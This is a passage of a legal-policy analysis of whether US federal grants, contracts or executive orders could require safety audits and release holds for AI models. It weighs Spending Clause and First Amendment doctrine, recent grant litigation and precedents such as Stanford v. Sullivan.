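The clear notice rule also protects private recipients of federal money. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the comparison between funding conditions and contracts to a private physical therapy business that took federal health money. It held that the business did not have notice that it could owe damages for emotional distress if it discriminated against a patient. An AI company could make a similar argument if the government penalized it for an unaudited release and the grant terms had not made that penalty clear.

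*Dole*'s requirement that a condition relate to the funded program applies less clearly to private recipients, because the courts developed it in disputes with states. When private recipients challenge a condition, they more often rely on their own constitutional rights, and for an AI developer the obvious one is free speech.

### An agency using its grant statute

NSF might not need a new law to require audits. Its 1950 founding statute lets it fund the scientific activities it "deems necessary" to carry out its purposes, which gives it considerable freedom over how a funded project is run. This wording supports requiring an audit of the funded model reasonably well, but it is a weak basis for banning the release of privately funded models. NSF also couldn't rely on courts to accept a broader reading, because since *Loper Bright* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's interpretation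 of an ambiguous statute.

A dispute during President Trump's first term shows how judges treat conditions that an agency adds on its own. In 2017 the Justice Department told cities that they could receive police grants only if they let immigration agents into their jails and said when certain prisoners were due for release. The department relied partly on a statute that mentioned "special conditions". Four federal appeals courts ruled that Congress had not given the department this power, but the Second Circuit ruled that it had.

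The police grants were formula grants, so the statute fixed each recipient's share. An agency has more room when it runs a competition. In a separate 2019 case, the Ninth Circuit let the Justice Department award extra points to police departments that promised to cooperate on immigration. NSF could likewise give extra points to applicants that volunteered for an audit. That would be weaker than a requirement, but the terms of the award could make the promise binding on the winners. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists a mild precedent, an Education Department rule of April 2026 that set AI priorities for education grants.

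The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) authority to impose audits on every agency's grants at once is less obvious. The Center for American Progress's *The White House* traces OMB's role to two statutes, one on the consistent use of grants and contracts and the other on financial management. It proposes that OMB add AI risk to the Uniform Guidance and urge agencies to impose AI conditions, but only where the statutes governing the funding allow them.

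The law firm Greenberg Traurig also pointed out, in *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, that nobody had previously read OMB's statutes as letting it write regulations that bind recipients. Senate Democrats went further in a letter of July 1, 2026, telling OMB that its proposed rewrite of the guidance exceeded its authority. A government-wide audit rule would be open to the same objection, especially because model safety has little to do with financial management.

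An agency also cannot use its discretion to override Congress's instructions. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to cap its overhead payments to universities at 15%, although Congress's spending laws restricted such changes. The First Circuit upheld a permanent ban on the cap in January 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Permanently Vacating and Prohibiting NIH* (2026).

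### An executive order

Bullock and colleagues were more confident in the President's power over contracts than over grants because the Procurement Act of 1949 lets the President "prescribe policies and directives" for government purchasing. Courts have generally upheld orders with a "reasonably close nexus" to the Act's stated purpose, an economical and efficient purchasing system. Bullock and colleagues considered that standard lenient and expected an order putting safety terms in all AI-related contracts to meet it. They expected any condition on grants to come from legislation because the Spending Clause empowers Congress, but they saw plausible arguments for presidential power in some circumstances.

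Presidents have used the Procurement Act to issue orders on racial discrimination, wage and price standards, checks on workers' immigration status, and paid sick leave, according to the Center for American Progress.

Courts have read the Act more narrowly since 2021. That September, President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits sided with challengers in 2022 and early 2023, broadly because they thought the Act covered how the government buys things, not the health of contractors' employees. The Fifth Circuit also applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency or president needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of great economic or political importance. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate but vacated its decision after Biden withdrew the order.

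Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees produced a similar split. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in April 2024, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that November that the President had exceeded his authority. The Fifth Circuit upheld it in February 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order the next month, and the Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement.

These decisions support about half of Bullock and colleagues' prediction. An agency that buys access to a chatbot has an obvious interest in its safety, so even a judge who reads the Act narrowly could accept an audit of that product as a kind of quality control. But Bullock and colleagues also described a contract clause that would bar publication of any sufficiently advanced model until someone had reviewed it. That clause would use the government's purchases to control what the company offers to everyone else. A company could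 cite the vaccine cases against it, and the President could also expect a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

The Center for American Progress argued that the reasoning in the adverse rulings would not apply to its proposal for contractors. The proposal would regulate the AI tools that contractors use to manage their staff, which is closer to setting ordinary workplace standards than to banning a model's release.

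The President has fared worse in court on grant conditions. In January 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2018 that he could not do this without authority from Congress. In September 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions on disaster and security grants to the states that had sued, ruling that the conditions were arbitrary and violated the Spending Clause.

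A president who wanted AI audits would therefore do better to tell agencies to use whatever authority their own statutes give them. The current administration is unlikely to do this, since Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing of AI models.

### The broadband condition of December 2025

President Trump has already used federal money to discourage states from regulating AI. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, puts a condition on part of the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which connects homes and businesses to the internet. A state with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" would lose access to any BEAD money left over after paying for its network, as far as federal law allows. Agencies must also consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.

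After the order, according to AI Law Wiki, the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department flagged laws for the task force in an assessment published that March.

A state that lost broadband money would have good arguments under the Spending Clause cases. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to extend internet access, and the statute did not warn states that their AI laws could affect their share. Broadband access is also only loosely related to AI regulation. The government could reply that broadband networks carry AI services and that conflicting state laws discourage the investment that makes those networks useful, but that link is weaker than the one between highways and drunk driving. Coercion would be harder to prove because leftover broadband money is a small part of a state's budget.

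The order is also weaker because Congress considered a similar condition and dropped it. In the summer of 2025, senators drafted a provision that would have given states new broadband money if they paused their AI laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Under the Supreme Court's steel seizure case of 1952, a president has the least power when acting against the will of Congress. The administration could answer that Congress did not forbid the condition by declining to enact it.

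If judges let the executive attach AI terms to broadband funding under a statute that never mentions AI, a later president could cite their decision to support audit terms. If they reject the AI terms as a violation of the separation of powers, an audit condition imposed by executive order would probably fail too. NSF could still argue that an audit requirement in its own AI research awards is different, because it would concern the work NSF was paying for.

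### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent litigation is about grants that the Trump administration ended early. It affects an audit condition because a recipient that refuses an audit may lose its award and then need a court that can order a remedy.

*Department of Education v. California* began in March 2025, when eight states sued over about $600 million in cancelled teacher-training grants. A district judge in Massachusetts ordered the department to restore them. On April 4 the Supreme Court suspended his order, finding that he probably lacked jurisdiction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S Department of Education*, the Court reasoned that a claim for money promised under a contract belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court.

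The case then went back to Massachusetts, where a second judge ruled in November 2025 that she could not revive the grants but could still decide whether the department had broken the law. If she finds that it did, recipients can seek their money in the claims court. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Education (2026) filed its arguments for a judgment without trial, and the case was still open that July.

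In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, decided in August 2025, the Supreme Court more explicitly divided grant disputes between federal district courts and the Court of Federal Claims. NIH had issued internal guidance against funding research on subjects such as diversity programs and gender identity, then ended existing grants based on that guidance. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down both the guidance and the terminations. Five justices suspended the part of his judgment that restored the grants, and a different group of five left in place the part that struck down the guidance.

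Only Justice Barrett was in both majorities. Four justices would have let the district court hear everything, and the other four would have suspended the whole judgment. Barrett thought that a challenge to a general policy belongs in a district court, while a challenge to the termination of a particular grant belongs in the claims court. She accepted that plaintiffs might have to bring the two challenges one after the other.

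The NIH case then returned to the First Circuit. Manganis (2026) reported in *1st Circ. Questions Feds' Mootness Claim In NIH Grant Suits* that judges at the January 2026 hearing appeared to resist the government's claim that new guidance and a partial settlement had made the dispute moot. Georgetown Law's docket for the appeal runs to March 19, 2026, and lists no ruling.

This division would be a serious problem for the universities in the invented award. Suppose NSF added an unlawful audit term and ended their grant when they refused to comply. They could ask a district court to strike down the audit policy, but winning would not by itself restart the payments. They would have to seek the money in the claims court, perhaps years later, after giving up their reservation on 10,000 chips. Many recipients would accept the audit instead, so an audit condition with a weak legal basis could work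 for some time, at least with recipients that could not wait for the money.

Other courts have been working out where the line falls:

- In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a mass freeze of climate and infrastructure grants by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other agencies. As Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reported, it also said that agencies could not be forced to pay the grants out.
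- On November 2 the administration asked the Supreme Court to let it cancel grants from a $20 billion EPA climate program. Johansson (2026), in *EPA climate grants*, explains that the petition again asks which court should hear the recipients' case, and whether a grant statute that Congress later repealed can still protect their awards. The Court had not decided by December 3 whether to take the case. The recipients keep their protection against termination for now, but a separate agreement keeps the money frozen.
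- On November 16 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal over NSF and humanities grants to University of California researchers. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) notes that this leaves in place a Ninth Circuit ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment.

Harvard's case is closer to a dispute over an audit condition. In April 2025 the administration demanded that Harvard change its hiring, admissions and governance, and have an outside party audit its students and staff for "viewpoint diversity". Harvard refused, and the government froze more than $2 billion in grants. A district judge ruled for Harvard that September, partly on free speech grounds. When the First Circuit heard the appeal in October 2026, its judges seemed inclined to agree that the district court was the proper court for the case,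 according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

The government could much more easily defend an audit of whether a language model helps people make pathogens than an audit of professors' opinions. But Harvard's case suggests that a private university can get a district court to hear its objections when the government uses existing grants to demand something new.

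### Procedure and existing awards

An agency with the power to require audits must still follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how agencies make rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The APA does not apply to the President, so opponents of an executive order on audits would usually sue the agencies that carried it out.

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, but exempts matters relating to grants and contracts. The National Science Foundation could therefore put an audit requirement straight into a funding notice unless another law or its own rules required consultation. Some agencies have waived the exemption. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, did so in 1971 and reversed that decision in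 early 2025.

Even with the exemption, NSF must give sensible reasons for the condition. It would have to explain why it chose a threshold of 10^24 operations over 10^25, why the expected safety benefit justified the cost and delay, and whether enough competent auditors existed. It would also have to address evidence against its choice. An open consultation would take longer, but it would help NSF build a record to defend in court.

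Woolhandler (2026) argues in the *Administrative Law Review* that officials have long had to avoid arbitrary decisions about government contracts and grants. The article uses the history of both to dispute some lawyers' view that grants are favours the government can withdraw as it likes. The Ninth Circuit applied the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) in this way in February 2026, when it refused to pause an order protecting school mental health grants. It agreed that the Education Department had probably violated the APA by sending across-the-board discontinuation notices to 138 recipients (Bloomberg Law, *Education Department Loses Bid to Block Mental Health Grants*, 2026).

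Vague definitions are another risk. NIH's challengers complained that the agency never defined the research it would no longer fund, and the trial judge found its conduct "breathtakingly arbitrary and capricious", according to the First Circuit's July 2025 account. When the case reached the Supreme Court, Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, writing that the APA does not require agencies to define every term in internal guidance. Unlike internal guidance, an audit condition would bind recipients directly, so NSF would be unwise to rely on his view and leave "dangerous capability" undefined.

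#### Adding an audit to an award already made

In *Pennhurst*, the Supreme Court warned Congress against surprising states with new conditions after they had accepted federal money. Executive agencies have tried to do something similar to existing grants by using the termination clause in section 200.340 of the Uniform Guidance to end those that no longer match their priorities. Twenty states and several other plaintiffs challenged this practice. They had at least 1,180 active grants, worth more than $5.39 billion, from agencies including NSF.

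On July 17, 2026, Judge Talwani (2026) ruled for the states in *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget*. She declared that the clause does not allow terminations based on priorities "that an agency identifies after granting the award" (quoted in Lawyers Weekly, 2026). In November, she refused to suspend her judgment and criticised the government for slowing the case down, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*.

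Under this reading, if NSF made the award without an audit term and decided a year later that unaudited models were against its priorities, it could not end the grant for that reason. National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026) points out, however, that the ruling restores no money and leaves agencies free to set new priorities for future awards. Private universities and companies were not among the plaintiffs, so they would probably have to persuade another judge to read the clause the same way.

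NSF could still ask existing grantees to agree to an audit when they need their grants amended. Large research projects often need amendments for more money or time, and an agency can ask the recipient to accept new terms in return. If the universities wanted another $9 million for a second training run, NSF could agree on condition that they had the resulting model audited. OMB planned to apply its own new rules partly through amendments. McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance* explains that the rules would apply to all new awards and amendments in 2027, so a recipient could come under them by accepting a change to an old grant.

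## Free speech limits on holding back a model

Even if a statute clearly authorizes an audit condition, the condition could still violate the First Amendment. The universities in the invented award could argue that publishing a model is speech, and that making them wait for a certificate is a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. They could also argue that NSF cannot use a grant to impose a restriction that the government could not impose by law. NSF would probably keep its condition if it rebutted any one of these arguments.

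### Whether publishing a model is speech

American courts first faced a similar question in the 1990s, over encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. Export rules required a licence, and the State Department refused one for both his academic paper and his source code, the human-readable text of a program.

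Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed that his source code was speech, reasoning that cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It took no position on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before the rehearing. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) notes that the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

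In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score. But the court didn't strike down the rules. It told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech. A year later, the Second Circuit applied the same test to a program that unlocked DVDs, and upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did.

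#### Weights compared with source code

The code that the universities write to train their model looks a lot like Junger's, but the weights are a list of billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read. Rozenshtein argues that the weights are closer to object code because they mainly tell a machine how to process an input. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of possible lawsuits against approval rules for AI models, Mark and Scher (2025) likewise expect courts to protect training algorithms but not weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no person writes the weights, so they are almost never anyone's expression.

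A university can reasonably reply that it publishes weights so that other scientists can examine the model, check the results and build on them. The Ninth Circuit gave peer review as one of the expressive uses of Bernstein's code. Rozenshtein answers with the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over, yet nobody thinks a padlock is speech. This analogy works well against the claim that all weights are speech, but it is less convincing for a research model that accompanies a paper about its inner workings, because the weights are part of the evidence.

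Other writers look at the text a model produces. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise protected editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court extended the protection editors have to social media companies that curate users' posts. Paradis (2024) cited the same decision in warning that rules aimed at language models raise urgent free speech questions. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) disagree, arguing in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it. Salib takes a middle position, placing AI outputs in less protected categories, alongside tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers.

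The argument from users' rights is stronger for hosted models than for open-weight ones. As Rozenshtein notes, hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude without needing the weights. A hold on publishing weights would not affect them, but a hold on a hosted release would stop people from using the model at all. A hold on publishing weights is therefore easier to defend, and it also matters more for safety because nobody can recall published weights.

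#### The Third Circuit's ruling of 2026

The most detailed recent decision on code as speech is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Defense Distributed publishes computer files for 3D-printing untraceable plastic guns. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state. The company argued that all computer code is protected speech.

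The court disagreed. It held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that anyone claiming its protection must show that the particular use communicates ideas. It said judges should consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys. Defense Distributed lost because it gave too little detail about its files in its complaint and had turned down a chance to add more.

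Under this approach, the universities would need to tell a court who would study their weights and what those people could learn. A company releasing weights mainly so customers can run a chatbot would find this harder.

The Supreme Court may change the test. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked it in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without any further showing, and argued that the appeals courts disagree on this question. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) lists New Jersey's November 25 opposition but no decision on whether the Court will take the case.

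No court has decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of language models is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In October, Vagle (2026) still described the status of weights as unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

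### Approval before publication

If weights are speech, courts must still decide how strictly to review a hold on their release. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A "classic" restraint forbids a particular publication, as when the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers. The government must then show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, which it almost never can. An "administrative" restraint is a licensing system, in which an official must approve publication first. Mark and Scher classify approval rules for AI releases as administrative restraints and expect courts to permit them if they contain enough safeguards.

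Courts have required that systems requiring government approval before speech have clear standards, prompt decisions, access to court for the applicant, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They do not require these safeguards of a system that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, without regard to content.

Some parts of an audit would be content-neutral, such as a check on whether the developer stores its weights securely. A virology test is harder to classify because the result depends on what the model writes. Mark and Scher think it is closer to a check on conduct than to censorship, but they accept that a court could call it content-based. It would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press* (2009) describes as requiring the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

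Mark and Scher believe the government could meet this standard for biological weapons. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher are less confident about the danger of humans losing control of AI, which a judge might find too speculative.

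*Holder* is an imperfect precedent for a release hold. The Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently and barred only help given to the listed groups or coordinated with them. Someone who publishes model weights addresses the general public, and most people who download them will have lawful purposes.

The invented award's standards would be fairly clear if they named the test and the score, such as 60% on 200 virology questions, instead of asking whether a model is "safe". Six weeks for the audit and two for the decision might also be prompt enough. But it would be risky to keep blocking the release after NSF misses its deadline. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that the censor must approve a film within a brief fixed period or go to court to stop it. NSF could reduce the risk by promising to approve the release or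 go to court within a similar period.

The burden of proof is a bigger problem for the Institute for Law and AI's proposal, under which a developer cannot publish a model until someone certifies it. If the auditors are unsure, the model stays unpublished. *Freedman* suggests that the government should bear the burden of proof in a case about speech.

Unpublished criteria would fail the requirement of clear standards. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework the White House could use to review advanced models. A grant condition that relied on a framework applicants couldn't read would be easy to challenge.

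Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection, and Vagle wants any licensing of weights to include First Amendment safeguards from the start. Mark and Scher expect slow agency rulemaking to be a larger obstacle to approval rules than free speech. Their analysis concerns rules that would bind every developer, whereas a grant recipient has agreed to hold back its model in return for money. A court would therefore also have to decide how much that agreement counts.

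### What a grant can buy

Three Supreme Court cases set most of the law on speech conditions attached to federal funding. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld, by 5 to 4, a rule that barred staff at federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients in the funded program. It reasoned that the government may decide what its program is for, and that a clinic could still offer abortion advice through a separate project with other money. Justice Blackmun, quoted by the Fund for Free Expression (1991), objected in dissent that the Court had never before upheld viewpoint-based suppression of speech just because the speakers depended on public money.

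*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned law schools that kept military recruiters off campus to protest the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Under a federal statute, their entire universities could lose federal funding unless the recruiters got the same access as other employers. The Court unanimously upheld the statute, reasoning that Congress could make access a condition of funding because it could have required the schools to admit recruiters directly. The Court upheld the condition even though it reached far beyond any funded project.

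In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), groups that took federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some feared that this would alienate the people they were trying to help and limit what they could say with private money. The Supreme Court ruled for them 6 to 2. It held that conditions may define the limits of a funded program but may not use the funding to control speech outside it. The Court acknowledged that these two kinds of condition can be hard to tell apart.

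#### A hold on the funded model

Suppose the award states: "The recipients shall not publish the weights of a model trained under this award until it has a certificate." *Rust* supports this draft because NSF is paying for a program that produces audited models, and the universities may still publish models that they train with other money.

The argument from *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) has two weak points. First, the Court said in that case that universities are a traditional sphere of free expression, where vague or overbroad funding conditions are suspect. Second, in *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), it struck down a limit on the arguments that federally funded lawyers could make, even though the limit applied to funded work. It explained *Rust* as a case in which the government was paying people to deliver its own message. NSF pays scientists to do research, so their publications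 look more like the lawyers' private speech than like the government's advice to patients in *Rust*.

#### A hold on every model

The broad draft says, "While this award is in force, the recipients shall not publish any large model without a certificate." If weights are speech, this condition looks very much like the one the Court rejected in 2013, because it uses a grant for one model to control the publication of others. The government's best reply is *FAIR*, under which Congress may attach to a grant a condition it could impose directly. Congress could require the audit directly if weights are not speech, or if a general law requiring audits would survive scrutiny. The broad draft's chances therefore depend almost entirely on the unsettled questions about weights and licensing, while the narrow draft has a decent chance of being upheld even if weights are fully protected.

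An agency could try to save the broad draft by letting a separate, unfunded affiliate publish without a certificate, as the clinics in *Rust* could run a separate project. But a company could then put all its commercial models into the affiliate and take the grant through a small research arm, so the broad draft would cover little more than the narrow one.

#### Terms on training

Conditions on training raise the same issue when they concern what a model will say. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of documents that set a model's values raises First Amendment problems. NSF would face less legal risk if it asked for computing logs, saved checkpoints and secure storage than if it told the universities which opinions to train into the model.

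The government already sets purchasing terms about content. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* (2026) describes Executive Order 14319, which tells agencies to buy only language models developed to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A vendor that does not comply could lose the contract and possibly face claims under the False Claims Act. An agency can defend such terms as a description of the product it wants for its own staff. It would have far more trouble defending a requirement that the version sold to the public also be neutral.

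### Stanford University v. Sullivan

The closest precedent for a release hold on federally funded university research involves an artificial heart device. In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, announced a five-year project to test an implanted pump that helps a diseased heart. Two institutions would each receive about $1.5 million and implant the device in ten patients. The institute said in its notice that the contract might include a "confidentiality of information" clause requiring researchers to get approval before publishing or publicly discussing preliminary results.

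Universities had long disliked the clause. In January 1980, when it was still a proposal, Milton Goldberg wrote to the health department on behalf of university business officers, who feared the suppression of valid findings (*Letter from Milton Goldberg to Murray Weinstein*, 1980). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Censorship Issue Stalls Research on Heart Device* (1991), the government said that universities had nevertheless accepted the clause for about a dozen years. Stanford had signed it in a few cases, which its lawyer called an oversight.

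The clause in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, required a researcher to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the government's contracting officer objected, the researcher could file a claim, and the officer had another 60 days to decide it. After that, the researcher's only recourse was to sue. The clause covered "preliminary unvalidated findings" that might threaten public health if people acted on them, and findings that could have adverse effects on the agency. The government wanted to combine the results from both institutions before anyone announced them, and to spare patients false hope.

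Stanford's Philip Oyer, a heart surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost 20 years, worried that the clause might bar him from publicly disagreeing with the majority view of the results. Stanford signed the contract in 1990 on the condition that the two sides settle its objections. They failed to agree, and the institute withdrew the contract on August 31. Stanford University News Service's *U.S. District Court Rules Against Censorship of Research Data* (1991) reports that St. Louis University had the contract six days later. Stanford sued that October, and Harvard filed a brief supporting it.

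Judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford on September 26, 1991, four months after *Rust*. The government had conceded that it could not impose this restraint on scientists it did not fund, so the question was whether funding them changed that. Greene thought it did not. The clinic staff in *Rust* could speak freely outside the funded program, but Oyer's team could not discuss its preliminary findings anywhere, even on its own time, for five years. The clause was also too vague to impose on a university. It left unclear when a finding counted as validated, how likely a threat to health had to be, and what would count as an adverse effect on the agency. A careful researcher would therefore publish only what the officer, who was apparently not a scientist, had cleared.

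Greene ordered the department to give Stanford the contract without the clause. He feared that a ruling for the government would invite censorship "wherever public funds flow".

#### How far the ruling reaches model weights

Several parts of Greene's opinion would help the universities. He treated science as fully protected speech. He also held that a temporary restraint is still a restraint, so the eight-week delay in the hypothetical award would not be excused just because it ends. His questions about vagueness would also apply to an award that withholds a certificate from any model with "dangerous capabilities".

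But nobody doubted that a surgeon's account of his results was speech. Greene also found it impossible to separate what the team had learned on the project from what it already knew, because that would require examining the researchers' thoughts. A model is much easier to separate from what researchers know, because its weights are a file with a known hash. NSF could hold back that file while the universities publish papers about the model and give talks.

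Greene dismissed the health argument partly because only 20 heart devices would be available, all under strict control. By contrast, anyone could copy an open-weight model, so NSF would have a better reason to hold one back, provided that NSF's tests had found a real danger.

Greene's distinction between the grantee and the project is also open to question. Because the clause covered the funded project's findings, another judge could have seen it as the kind of project limit that *Rust* allows. Greene's ruling is a district court decision, so it does not bind any other judge.

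Later Supreme Court cases have both helped and hurt Greene's reasoning. The 2013 ruling on HIV funding confirmed that the government may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the program. *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) weakened the vagueness argument by allowing looser standards when the government awards money than when it regulates. However, *Finley* was about choosing which artists to fund, whereas a hold would stop a recipient from publishing finished work. *Velazquez* came closer to supporting Greene because it protected private speech even inside a funded program.

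### Funding as pressure since 2025

Judges have applied these cases to the second Trump administration's dealings with universities. In September 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had retaliated against Harvard for refusing its demands and had attached unconstitutional conditions to its research money. The Ninth Circuit thought the government had probably discriminated against a viewpoint by cutting University of California grants because officials associated them with diversity, equity and inclusion. In November 2025, a district judge in San Francisco temporarily barred the administration from using funding cuts to force changes at the University of California.

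These rulings do not bar an audit for dangerous abilities, because it is not aimed at a viewpoint. They would matter if officials used the audit selectively, for example by demanding it only from universities that had criticised the administration, or by failing a model because of its political answers. The university could then cite the pattern of decisions as evidence of retaliation, even if each audit looked reasonable. An independent auditor and a fixed test would make such a case harder to bring.

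Courts sometimes allow conditions that reach beyond the funded project. In March 2025, the Fourth Circuit let the administration enforce, during an appeal, a term requiring grantees to certify that they ran no diversity programs that violated anti-discrimination law. The term covered programs without federal grant funding, but only if they were already illegal. The ruling is consistent with *FAIR* and suggests that a broad audit condition would be much safer if Congress first required the audit by law, regardless of funding.

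The AI company Anthropic has also won a case of this kind, over contracts. It had a dispute with the Pentagon after refusing to drop its limits on certain military uses of its models. In June, Noble and McSherry (2026) argued in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the department's actions against the company were unconstitutional, and in late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, read the decision as a warning against flimsy claims of national security threats and hostile social media posts by officials. A government that held back a model on security grounds would therefore want to keep a written record of test results and have its officials avoid public comment on the developer.

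### Directive 189 and the duty to share results

A release hold would also conflict with some of the government's own rules, because federal research policy has pushed grantees to publish for decades. The oldest of these rules is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985 amid fears that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American science. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not industrial development or proprietary research.

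The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency should classify the research, and it should consider doing so before making the award. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified, federally funded fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001, and the Defense Department did so in 2010.

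A university model built for science and meant for publication looks like fundamental research, though an agency might argue that a finished model is closer to a product. If the directive applies, NSF could not use its general power to make grants to add a hold for unclassified weights. Classifying the weights would defeat the purpose of the project, because the universities could not then publish them. Congress could authorise the hold by statute. The directive is an instruction from a president to his agencies, so a later president could also change it, and a university probably could not sue to enforce it.

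Agencies have tried to get around this openness before. Hogan Lovells (2003) describes a February 2002 Defense Department draft that would have required researchers to get approval before discussing or publishing findings from any unclassified research the military sponsored. The department withdrew the draft after academics and others objected.

A university that accepts a hold could also lose its exemption from export controls on research. The exemption depends on researchers being free to publish, so a publication restriction can suspend it until the restriction ends. During the audit, the university might then need a licence before letting some foreign students work with controlled technology. The problem largely disappears once the weights are public because, as Bullock and colleagues note, the main export rules generally don't cover published software.

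The other duty to share comes from public access policy. In August 2022 the White House told research agencies to make papers from funded work, and the data behind them, freely available on publication, and to have their policies in force by the end of 2025. NSF separately expects grantees to share their data and supporting materials within a reasonable time. It is unclear under either policy whether a model's weights count as data. Under section 200.315 of the Uniform Guidance, the government keeps a right to publish work produced under an award, so an agency could in theory release a model that its own auditor had not cleared.

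The award's terms would have to resolve these conflicts. They could apply the sharing duties to the weights only after certification, commit the government not to exercise its right to publish until then, and exempt papers, training code and ordinary data from the hold. Some of that exempt material could still be sensitive, such as a list of the prompts that got dangerous answers from the model. If NSF wanted to hold back the sensitive material too, it would be restraining written scientific findings, and *Stanford* would apply much more strongly.

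## Earlier cases of research funding used to control hazardous science

Federal agencies have attached safety conditions to funding for dangerous research for half a century, mostly in biology. Their record gives some evidence of how much research such conditions can cover and how long they are likely to last. Stanford University has also tried a similar safety review for AI grants in its own program, without a federal rule requiring it.

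### The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA out of one organism and splicing it into another. Some of the scientists worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group of them asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to work out precautions. NIH built on these precautions in the Guidelines it issued in June 1976.

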